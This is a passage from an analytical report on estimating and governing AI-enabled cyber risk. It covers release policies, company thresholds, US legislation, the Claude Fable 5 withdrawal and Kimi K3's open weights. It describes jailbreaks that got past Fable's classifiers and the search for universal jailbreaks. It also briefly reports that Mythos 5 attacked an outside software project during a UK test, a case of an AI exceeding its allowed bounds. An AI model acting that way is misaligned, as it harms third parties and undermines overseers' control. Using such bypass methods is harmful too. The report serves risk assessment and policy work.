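The developer would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure that a public service creates, leaving about 1.5%. A limit of $500 million would require a multiplier of 0.74% or less. Trusted access averages 0.47%, so it meets both targets on these assumptions. Filters alone leave 58% of the exposure, about 40 times what the looser target allows.

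The $1 billion comes from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law, which concerns property damage from a single incident, whereas the calculation adds up many smaller losses over a year. Anterola and colleagues use the legal figure only as a rough reference point, and no law makes $1 billion of expected cybercrime losses a year acceptable.

The target also depends on the size of cybercrime without AI. If the true total is $100 billion a year, a developer could leave 7.4% of the exposure in place. If it is $1 trillion, the limit is 0.74%, and trusted access would add $0.63 billion a year. That still meets the target, but the margin is small given that the multipliers are guesses. A public service misses the target across this whole range of totals.

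To judge whether any real programme reaches 1.5%, auditors would need to know how often impostors pass identity checks, how often jailbreaks work, how many accounts criminals take over and how well the developer protects the weights. Much of this information may not be public.

Theft of the weights could use up the whole allowance. If thieves published them, the added harm would be $135.8 billion a year on these figures, so a 0.7% yearly chance of such a theft adds about $1 billion to the expected harm. The expected harm from internal use stays below $10 million only if that chance is less than about 1 in 13,000. A thief might keep the model private, which would do less damage, but a chance that low is still a very demanding assumption about a company's security.

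### Testing the assumptions

About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from the first two tiers (fraud, stolen accounts and routine ransomware), so most of the total has little to do with the model's measured ability to break into a large company. A model that succeeded twice in ten tries, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, would add $55.9 billion. One that failed every time would still add $49.9 billion, because the assumed rise in fraud doesn't depend on the test. By this calculation, the expected harm from public release was already far above $1 billion a year for models that could not complete a single simulated attack. Either the world has been accepting that much harm, or the assumptions about fraud are too pessimistic.

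Part of the problem may be that Anterola and colleagues count the benefit of defensive AI as zero, although companies use AI to find flaws, filter out scams and respond to attacks. They acknowledge that defensive AI is probably most mature against the common attacks that make up most of their total. If it cancelled half of the added harm in the first two tiers, the figure for a public service would drop to $43.1 billion. If it cancelled all of the added harm in those tiers, $18.25 billion would remain, and defenders would have to cancel about 95% of that remainder to get below $1 billion.

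The releases also differ in how much they help defenders. A public service gives access to small firms and volunteer programmers who would not get into a trusted-access programme, and published weights let them run the model on their own computers. The calculation includes the extra attackers but not these extra defenders, so a developer cannot use it to decide which release is best overall.

The total is also too low because it applies the higher success rates only to the extra attacks that AI makes possible, and assumes existing criminals carry on as before. If everyone in the first three tiers used the model and achieved those rates, the existing attacks would cost another $96.5 billion a year, more than the entire original estimate for a public service.

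The baseline also leaves out other AI models. If criminals could download an equally capable model from another developer, the marginal risk of a public release would be much smaller than $67.9 billion, and the benefit of vetting would shrink similarly.

#### How much of this is catastrophe

Hardly any of the $67.9 billion expected loss comes from catastrophes. In tier 5, a successful attack costs an average of $3 billion if it targets infrastructure and $10 billion if it targets a whole country. According to the calculation, a public release would add one such success about every 380 years. It would also add one successful tier 4 attack through software suppliers about every three years, at an average cost of $500 million, and a few of those might exceed $1 billion. None of the ten kinds of attack has an average cost close to the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's higher threshold for severe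 harm.

The low figures for the top tiers are assumptions as well. If the extra attacks there succeeded as often as existing ones (10% or 20% of the time), the total for a public service would rise by only 5%, to about $71 billion, but the trusted-access figure would rise by more than half, to $0.49 billion. The top two tiers would then account for 38% of the trusted-access figure, up from 4%. Vetting removes most of the petty criminals, so an estimate of the remaining risk depends much more on what AI does for the most capable attackers, which is also where the evidence is thinnest.

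The calculation counts only harm from people who misuse the model. If an AI agent attacked an outside system on its own during a test, the damage would count as harm from internal use, which is estimated at close to zero. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as one reason for strengthening OpenAI's containment.

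### Nine attacks in more detail

Murray and colleagues, at the organisation SaferAI, count attackers and attempts per attacker separately, so they have four factors where Anterola and colleagues have three. Anterola and colleagues also hold the damage from each successful attack fixed. If AI raised each of the four factors by 25%, expected harm would rise by 144%, but a calculation with fixed damage would show a rise of only 95%.

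In the 2025 companion study mentioned earlier, the SaferAI team applied the four factors to nine attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They used simulations to account for the uncertainty in each factor when estimating the total risk. With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated risk rose for most of the nine attacks, and it rose most for phishing. In some cases AI mainly increased the number of attackers, while in others it mainly improved their chances of success or raised the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest change, partly because more attacks mean more chances of getting caught.

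The estimated risk fell in two cases, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The explanation was that unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, although part of the fall came from how the estimates handled uncertainty. Anterola and colleagues, working with a much stronger model, estimate that AI-assisted ransomware adds $12 billion a year in harm at large companies.

Human experts supplied estimates for only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small firms. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. For the other eight attacks, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. Where both gave estimates, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk than the model did, sometimes more than ten times as large, so the figures for the other attacks may be too low.

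The study assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, on the grounds that jailbreaks still work, so it does not cover the effect of release. It does cover how AI changes an attack, in much more detail than Anterola and colleagues' calculation. An obvious next step would be to multiply its results by an exposure multiplier for each kind of release, once someone has measured these multipliers.

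Murray and colleagues argue that an advantage of numbers is that people can check them. If a calculation predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses hardly change, something is wrong with it. The rise in this case would be much harder to see, because an extra $67.9 billion is about 14% of $500 billion and estimates of total cybercrime differ by a factor of ten. Researchers would need to repeat the same survey every year to have much chance of detecting it, and would still have to separate AI's effect from everything else that affects crime.

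### Harms that no scenario lists

These calculations cover only attacks that somebody thought to include. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that "God alone knows". It warns against what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

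Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed stories about AI disasters and that a second group, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely each story is and what it would cost. The two groups would work independently, and an agency would publish the results and commission the next story. The US terrorism insurance programme set a precedent when it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to calm some fears, because a vague danger can look much less likely once someone has to write down every step.

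In their mathematical model, disasters of a given type arrive at a certain rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss is the rate times the average loss. This equals N × P × h, with N × P as the rate, so each new scenario adds a row to a table like the one above. For example, a cyberattack with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and damage of $500 billion would add $0.5 billion to the expected harm. That would increase the total for a public service by less than 1%, although the attack would be the only true catastrophe in the table. If the attackers were a state that vetting failed to stop, the same row would more than double the expected harm under trusted access.

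The proposal would produce a longer list of scenarios, which is useful, but nobody could tell how many were still missing. Like the epidemic forecasters, the underwriters would have difficulty putting probabilities on events with no track record.

### How company thresholds treat likelihood

AI companies publish thresholds at which they promise or recommend stronger safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds mostly measure what a model can do, which is a source of risk, not the risk itself.

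OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, regardless of how many people would use it for an attack. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a model has High cyber capability if, for instance, it can automate a complete operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It has Critical capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open up new ones.

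OpenAI was still using these levels in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cited internal tests and expert assessments in announcing that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A capability threshold makes such early warnings possible because a company can act on a test result without first estimating how many criminals there are.

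Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is closer to the formula. Under version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In principle, this takes account of how many people would attack and how often they would succeed. A careful release doesn't directly affect whether a model reaches the threshold, though, because Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the version 3.1 update from April, sets its levels for models without additional mitigations.

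Anthropic relies on the argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. In its policy effective July 8, 2026, this argument has to cover both ordinary use and theft of the weights, so it directly addresses release and security. But Anthropic doesn't define "significantly", and it recommends this standard for the whole industry while saying it cannot commit to following it alone.

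The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version listed them as a possible danger without setting a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Catastrophic cyberattacks could still fall under the threshold for AI that automates research, because the argument recommended there covers catastrophic harm by any user, including the most capable states. But that threshold applies only once AI can replace or dramatically speed up top research teams.

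Anterola and colleagues describe a practical effect of these differences. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network attack, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to trigger. A company can restrict a model without a threshold, as Anthropic later did with Claude Mythos 5, but outsiders then have no published rule to check the decision against.

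Anterola and colleagues also propose a capability threshold. A developer should strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all with a fixed amount of computing power. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have met this threshold, but no model before 2026 would have. The threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures, which they would use afterwards to decide what kinds of release to examine most closely. Keeping the two separate seems sensible, because people can repeat the test today, while nobody has yet measured the multipliers.

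### What the laws count as catastrophic

Besides the thresholds given earlier (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage), California's SB 53 requires a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material", but it doesn't define either term with a probability. A company could reasonably argue that a one-in-a-million chance is not material, but it would have a harder time arguing that about the forecasts of 0.3% or 1.5% a year for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths.

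New York's RAISE Act originally used a different definition. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 referred to "critical harm", with a threshold of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). She signed it on condition that lawmakers would amend it (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. New York and California now define catastrophic risk in the same way (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

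Anthropic addresses the legal definition in separate compliance documents, not in its main policy. California also lets each developer write its own safety framework. Anterola and colleagues point out that the state can penalise a company for breaking that framework, but not for failing to meet an industry-wide threshold.

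## One model released in two versions: Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5

In a theoretical analysis, Anterola and colleagues held a model's capability fixed and varied who could use it. Anthropic did much the same with a real model in June 2026, when it released the model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 was available only to vetted organisations, while Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone and had much stronger safeguards. Three days later, Anthropic took both offline in response to a US government order.

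### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic had announced an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7 but did not release it to the public, mainly because of its skill at hacking, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). With little human guidance, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of such flaws. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model from the public.

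On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, the model solved all 35 challenges in each of ten tries, so the test can no longer measure progress. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, up from 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also asked it to build exploits from crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it very reliably. But nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, and the test ran without the browser's sandbox, which normally helps contain such an attack.

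Outside testers found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert over ten hours. The network had no active defenders and little monitoring. The model failed on a simulation of industrial control systems, and it could not find a new way out of a well-configured sandbox. Anthropic sensibly described these results as a lower bound. By late May, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos Preview could complete both of its simulated attacks, which no model had done before.

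The results are good evidence that the model raises an attacker's chance of success against a poorly defended company. They are weaker evidence about well-defended power grids or banks, which matter more for a catastrophe.

Anthropic relied mainly on vetting partners to keep Mythos Preview from attackers. Classifiers monitored how the partners used it but did not block anything, because a defender may have good reason to ask for an exploit.

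### What Glasswing achieved for defenders

Within about six weeks, the programme was finding flaws much faster than people could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers.

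| Serious flaws in open-source projects, May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| The model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Turned out to be real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that only an AI model had rated, because some maintainers asked for reports without waiting for a human check. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and many of the reports were recent, so the number of patches was bound to rise. The public dashboard covered flaws of every severity. It showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, or about 6%, when Coopersmith (2026) quoted it to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

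In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic asks people to trust figures without giving the details, and he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that public models can already find large numbers of flaws. It claims that Mythos has a bigger advantage in finding the most sophisticated flaws and in exploiting them, and the UK institute's results support the claim about exploitation.

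Five months into the programme, Anthropic claimed 421 fixes. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing Receipts* could not reconcile this number with Anthropic's public records, which were inconsistent with each other. VulnCheck still considers such tools very valuable for finding flaws. The programme has clearly helped defenders, but people outside Anthropic cannot tell how much.

A patch lowers an attacker's chance of success whichever model they use. But if a flaw is left unpatched, anyone who finds it with another model can still exploit it. The benefit of withholding Mythos Preview therefore depended on how many flaws defenders could fix before similar models became widely available, which Anthropic expected to happen soon.

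### How the safeguards work

In its May 22 update, Anthropic said no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of a Mythos-class model. It released such a model 18 days later. The company says it doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before the launch.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, classifiers check each exchange for signs of cyberattacks, dangerous biology or chemistry, and *distillation*, the large-scale copying of a model's abilities to train a competitor. If a classifier detects one of these, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic has also trained Fable to decline dangerous requests. It keeps all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, so that it can analyse past use for patterns of misuse.

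Each layer is meant to catch what the others miss. Suppose that a classifier misses one dangerous request in 50, the model fails to refuse one time in ten despite its training, and later monitoring misses half of what remains. If these failures are independent, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past all three layers. They are unlikely to be independent, because a request worded to look harmless could defeat several layers at once, so more than one in 1,000 would probably get through.

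Falling back to Opus 4.8 reduces marginal risk because an attacker who triggers the classifier gets help only from a model that was already public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A legitimate user still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the request were refused.

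Because false alarms do less harm, Anthropic can accept more of them. It deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the margin also protects against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and when the margin is wide, that behaviour may well be a harmless one that the classifiers blocked as a precaution. The main worry is a *universal jailbreak*, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour and would get through the margin.

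Before the launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for rewards and did not find one. The UK institute made progress towards one in a short period of testing. If the researchers' chance of success was the same in every hour, 1,000 hours without a success does not rule out an average rate of one success every 330 hours or so. Attackers with access to a public service can spend far more time than that. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and aims to make finding one slow and expensive enough for monitoring to catch the user first.

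When Anthropic ran hacking tests without trying to evade the safeguards, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress. That result looks much better than the estimate by Anterola and colleagues, in which filters leave around half of the exposure. However, these classifiers target hacking, and most of the losses in that estimate came from simpler crimes.

### The cost to legitimate users

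Anthropic's early data showed the safeguards interrupting fewer than 5% of sessions. Nearly all of those users were probably harmless. For example, if one session in 100,000 is malicious and 4% of sessions trigger the fallback, at least 3,999 of every 4,000 interrupted sessions are innocent. (The one in 100,000 is invented, but the result is similar for any small number.)

The average also doesn't show that the safeguards affect some users much more than others. Someone who uses Fable to draft reports may never notice the classifiers, while a biologist can't use it for most questions about biology. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports complaints from security professionals that the safeguards block much of their routine defensive work. Many of these professionals will never get into a trusted-access programme, so the safeguards weaken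 some of the defenders who might stop an attack.

### The withdrawal

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable in the week of its launch. They found a way to get the model to identify software flaws despite safeguards meant to prevent this. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this on June 11, and also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' models.

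The two sides describe the next day differently. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. David Sacks, an administration adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)).

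Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner within the country as an export, so the ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

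Mythos 5 returned first, on June 26, when the government approved access for a set of US organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic argues that the marginal risk was small. In its own tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had a great deal to gain from this result, but an outside expert came to a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask.

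Officials were more concerned that if someone could get past the safeguards for a minor task within days, someone else might soon do so for a major one. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the level of Mythos. Another source said that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the jailbreak finding as isolated. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort".

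The officials' concern had some basis, because a minor bypass is some evidence that a major one is possible. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the same technique works for dangerous tasks. Anthropic says the technique did not unlock any ability unique to Mythos-class models, and the directive included no details that would suggest otherwise. Based on public information, Anthropic has the better argument about this jailbreak. A short pause might still have been reasonable while the government checked, since a few weeks without Fable would do much less harm than a major cyberattack.

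The directive was a clumsy way to get a pause, though. A user's nationality is weak evidence of whether they intend an attack, and Americans commit cybercrimes too. The directive also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had permission to do what the jailbreak unlocked. It didn't affect Anthropic's other models, so the defenders could presumably go back to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. At a block rate of 99%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, so much depends on whether monitoring detects the repeated attempts before one succeeds. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

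Attackers could get the same help from other models, so blocking it in Fable probably did little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

### Four criteria for judging a jailbreak

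Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its proposal scores jailbreaks on four criteria, each of which affects a different part of the probability of harm.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It speeds up even experts, compared with other available tools | The chance that an attack succeeds |
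| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | How many kinds of attack become easier at once |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two, without skilled prompting | How many people can use it, and how often |
| Discoverability | It is already widely known online | How many people have it before the developer fixes it |

Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on capability gain, by Anthropic's account, and low on breadth. It might score high on ease, because Anthropic described it as relatively simple.

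The June proposal does not explain how to combine the scores, and the choice of method makes a big difference. A jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain, 0.2 for breadth and 0.9 for each of the other two criteria has an average of 0.5, which suggests it is moderately serious. Multiplying the scores gives zero, which is more sensible for a technique that gives attackers nothing new.

Multiplying the scores can also understate the risk. A universal jailbreak that only one group of experts knows might score 1 for both capability gain and breadth, 0.2 for ease and 0.1 for discoverability. The product is 0.02, but if that group works for a hostile state, one user may be enough to cause a disaster. The criteria don't cover who has the technique, so a government would still have to judge who those people are and what they want. The scores can also change quickly, since a secret technique becomes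 easy to find once somebody posts it.

### Trusted access in practice

Vetting reduces risk by keeping the number of users small, but the number of Mythos users grew quickly. Herrera and Nolan report that Glasswing began with 12 partners, all American technology or financial firms, and soon added about 40 more software companies. Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 other organisations, many overseas, which the government approved. Later the company told officials it had added about 50 more. If none of these overlap, more than 200 organisations had access or were due to get it.

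One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut it off when the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic. News reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The growing list damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The two sides had also fallen out over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models. The Amazon report may therefore have mattered less by itself than the government's account suggests.

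Each new partner is another organisation where an employee could misuse the model or a thief could take over an account. If each partner had an independent 0.1% chance of such an incident each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the yearly chance of at least one would be about 5% with 50 partners and 19% with 210. More partners also means more defenders fixing flaws, so a longer list is not necessarily a mistake. Vetting partners does not prevent harm that the model causes without a malicious user, as when Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project during a UK government test in July.

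Anthropic planned a separate trusted-access programme for biology. Approved researchers would get Fable with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards still on. Splitting access by subject limits the damage from a vetting mistake, because an impostor approved as a biologist would still face the cyber safeguards.

OpenAI already had a similar arrangement for GPT-5.5, with a public service and a trusted-access programme. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June the government asked OpenAI to limit its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, to vetted partners. Anthropic had chosen its own restrictions, and the government overrode them after the launch, while OpenAI received its request during the rollout. In both cases, officials were now helping to decide who could use a commercial model.

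### Who decides

President Trump had signed an executive order on this question on June 2, ten days before the directive. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to select those partners together with officials. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

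The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department's directive used separate powers over exports, but one person familiar with it told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on very shaky legal ground, because Congress never designed those powers for AI systems that people use over the internet. Lau and colleagues note that the department reserved the right to reconsider when it lifted the controls.

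The administration carried out parts of the order over the summer. It set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI discovers, and sent draft safety standards to AI companies for comment (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In September the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord with Trump that is also voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). As of December 2026, developers still make release decisions, and the government can try to overrule them but has published no standard for when it will.

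Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. Several proposals in Congress would create such a power.

| Proposal | Who could intervene | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Commerce secretary | A company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | After a serious incident outside structured testing |
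| Senate draft, September | Federal government | A model is unsafe |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Before release, in a review of 30 to 60 days |

The FRONTIER Act would also set up audits of developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). One of the act's two main sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, has been rewriting it to keep stronger state laws in force, but her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Senate draft would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

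The American AI Security Act would replace the voluntary access in the June order with a mandatory review. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

None of these proposals is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but AP reports that Trump still resists anything that might hold the industry back.

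The bills would also have handled the Fable case differently. An NSA review might have missed the jailbreak, since Amazon found it within days even though testers had examined Fable before its launch. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary would have had to argue that the jailbreak posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even though the technique also worked on weaker public models. The Kill Switch Act might not have applied, because Fable had been on sale for only three days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the act covers a system offered to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

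## Releasing a model's weights: Kimi K3 and other open models

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours because it still controlled access to the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights permanently loses that ability. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is one of the largest open-weight models ever released, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

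### Kimi K3 against the closed models

Four days before Kimi K3's weights came out, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint evaluation of its hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August. They found that Kimi K3 was ahead of the best earlier open model but far behind the leading American models.

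ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs website code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model for such work, from another Chinese company, Z.ai. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

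The other test was the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that Mythos Preview had completed in six of ten tries. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the leading American models got to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten tries. In the institutes' earlier tests, only four publicly released models had done so, all of them closed.

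With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But even a low rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. At a 10% success rate, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one such attempt with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. However, the simulated network has no defenders and clumsy attempts carry no penalty, whereas a real company might notice a failed attempt and block later ones.

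The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they based their overall rating on ExploitBench alone. Irregular, a security company that ran its own copy of the model, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the institutes' tasks. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so the scores compare what the models can do, not what the public can get from them. Someone who tries the same tasks on Fable 5 will face classifiers that prevented any progress in Anthropic's own tests. An attacker who cannot get past those classifiers may find the weaker open model more useful.

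### What publication changes

Publishing a model's weights raises the probability of access to nearly one for anyone with enough computing power. It also removes most of the developer's options for responding to misuse later. The developer cannot suspend an attacker's account or search request logs for signs of an attack, and investigators lose logs that might have helped them identify the attacker. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability a month after the release, the developer can correct the next version but cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

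Users can also remove the safeguards trained into a model. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers could defeat the safeguards of all 21 popular open models they tested. On a closed service, every attacker has to get past the safeguards, and the developer can respond to each attempt. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that with an open model, one person can remove the safeguards and share the result. If 500 skilled people each had an independent 1% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one of them would is over 99%.

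Altered copies are already common. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports more than 8,000 listings on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, though many are presumably small or out of date.

Publishing the weights made less difference than usual to the risk from Kimi K3's hacking skills, because its safeguards had not stopped the evaluators even before publication. Moonshot still gave up the chance to add better safeguards, watch for misuse and cut off users' access. Anterola and colleagues were guessing at the value of controls like these when they assumed that publishing weights doubles the harm of an unfiltered service.

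A model's size partly limits who can run it. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next model needs at least 217 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. However, many companies run open models for paying customers, as Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains in an analysis of terrorist misuse. Such a company could monitor its customers, but a criminal can look for one that doesn't. The same analysis cautions that removing the refusals from a frontier-sized model may not work and often damages the model.

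### Open models and biology

In 2026, Guerra's team at RAND evaluated several open-weight models for biological risk and found that their capabilities were quite close to those of frontier models. The safeguards were also cheap to remove. Guerra told RAND that a highly capable model without refusals is therefore "within reach of many capable actors".

This is good evidence about access and safeguards, but not about the remaining steps of getting the materials, building and testing the agent, making it into a weapon and releasing it. It also doesn't show whether a model might make someone want to cause harm. The Active Site trial, which tested some laboratory work, found little benefit for beginners even with safety classifiers switched off. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

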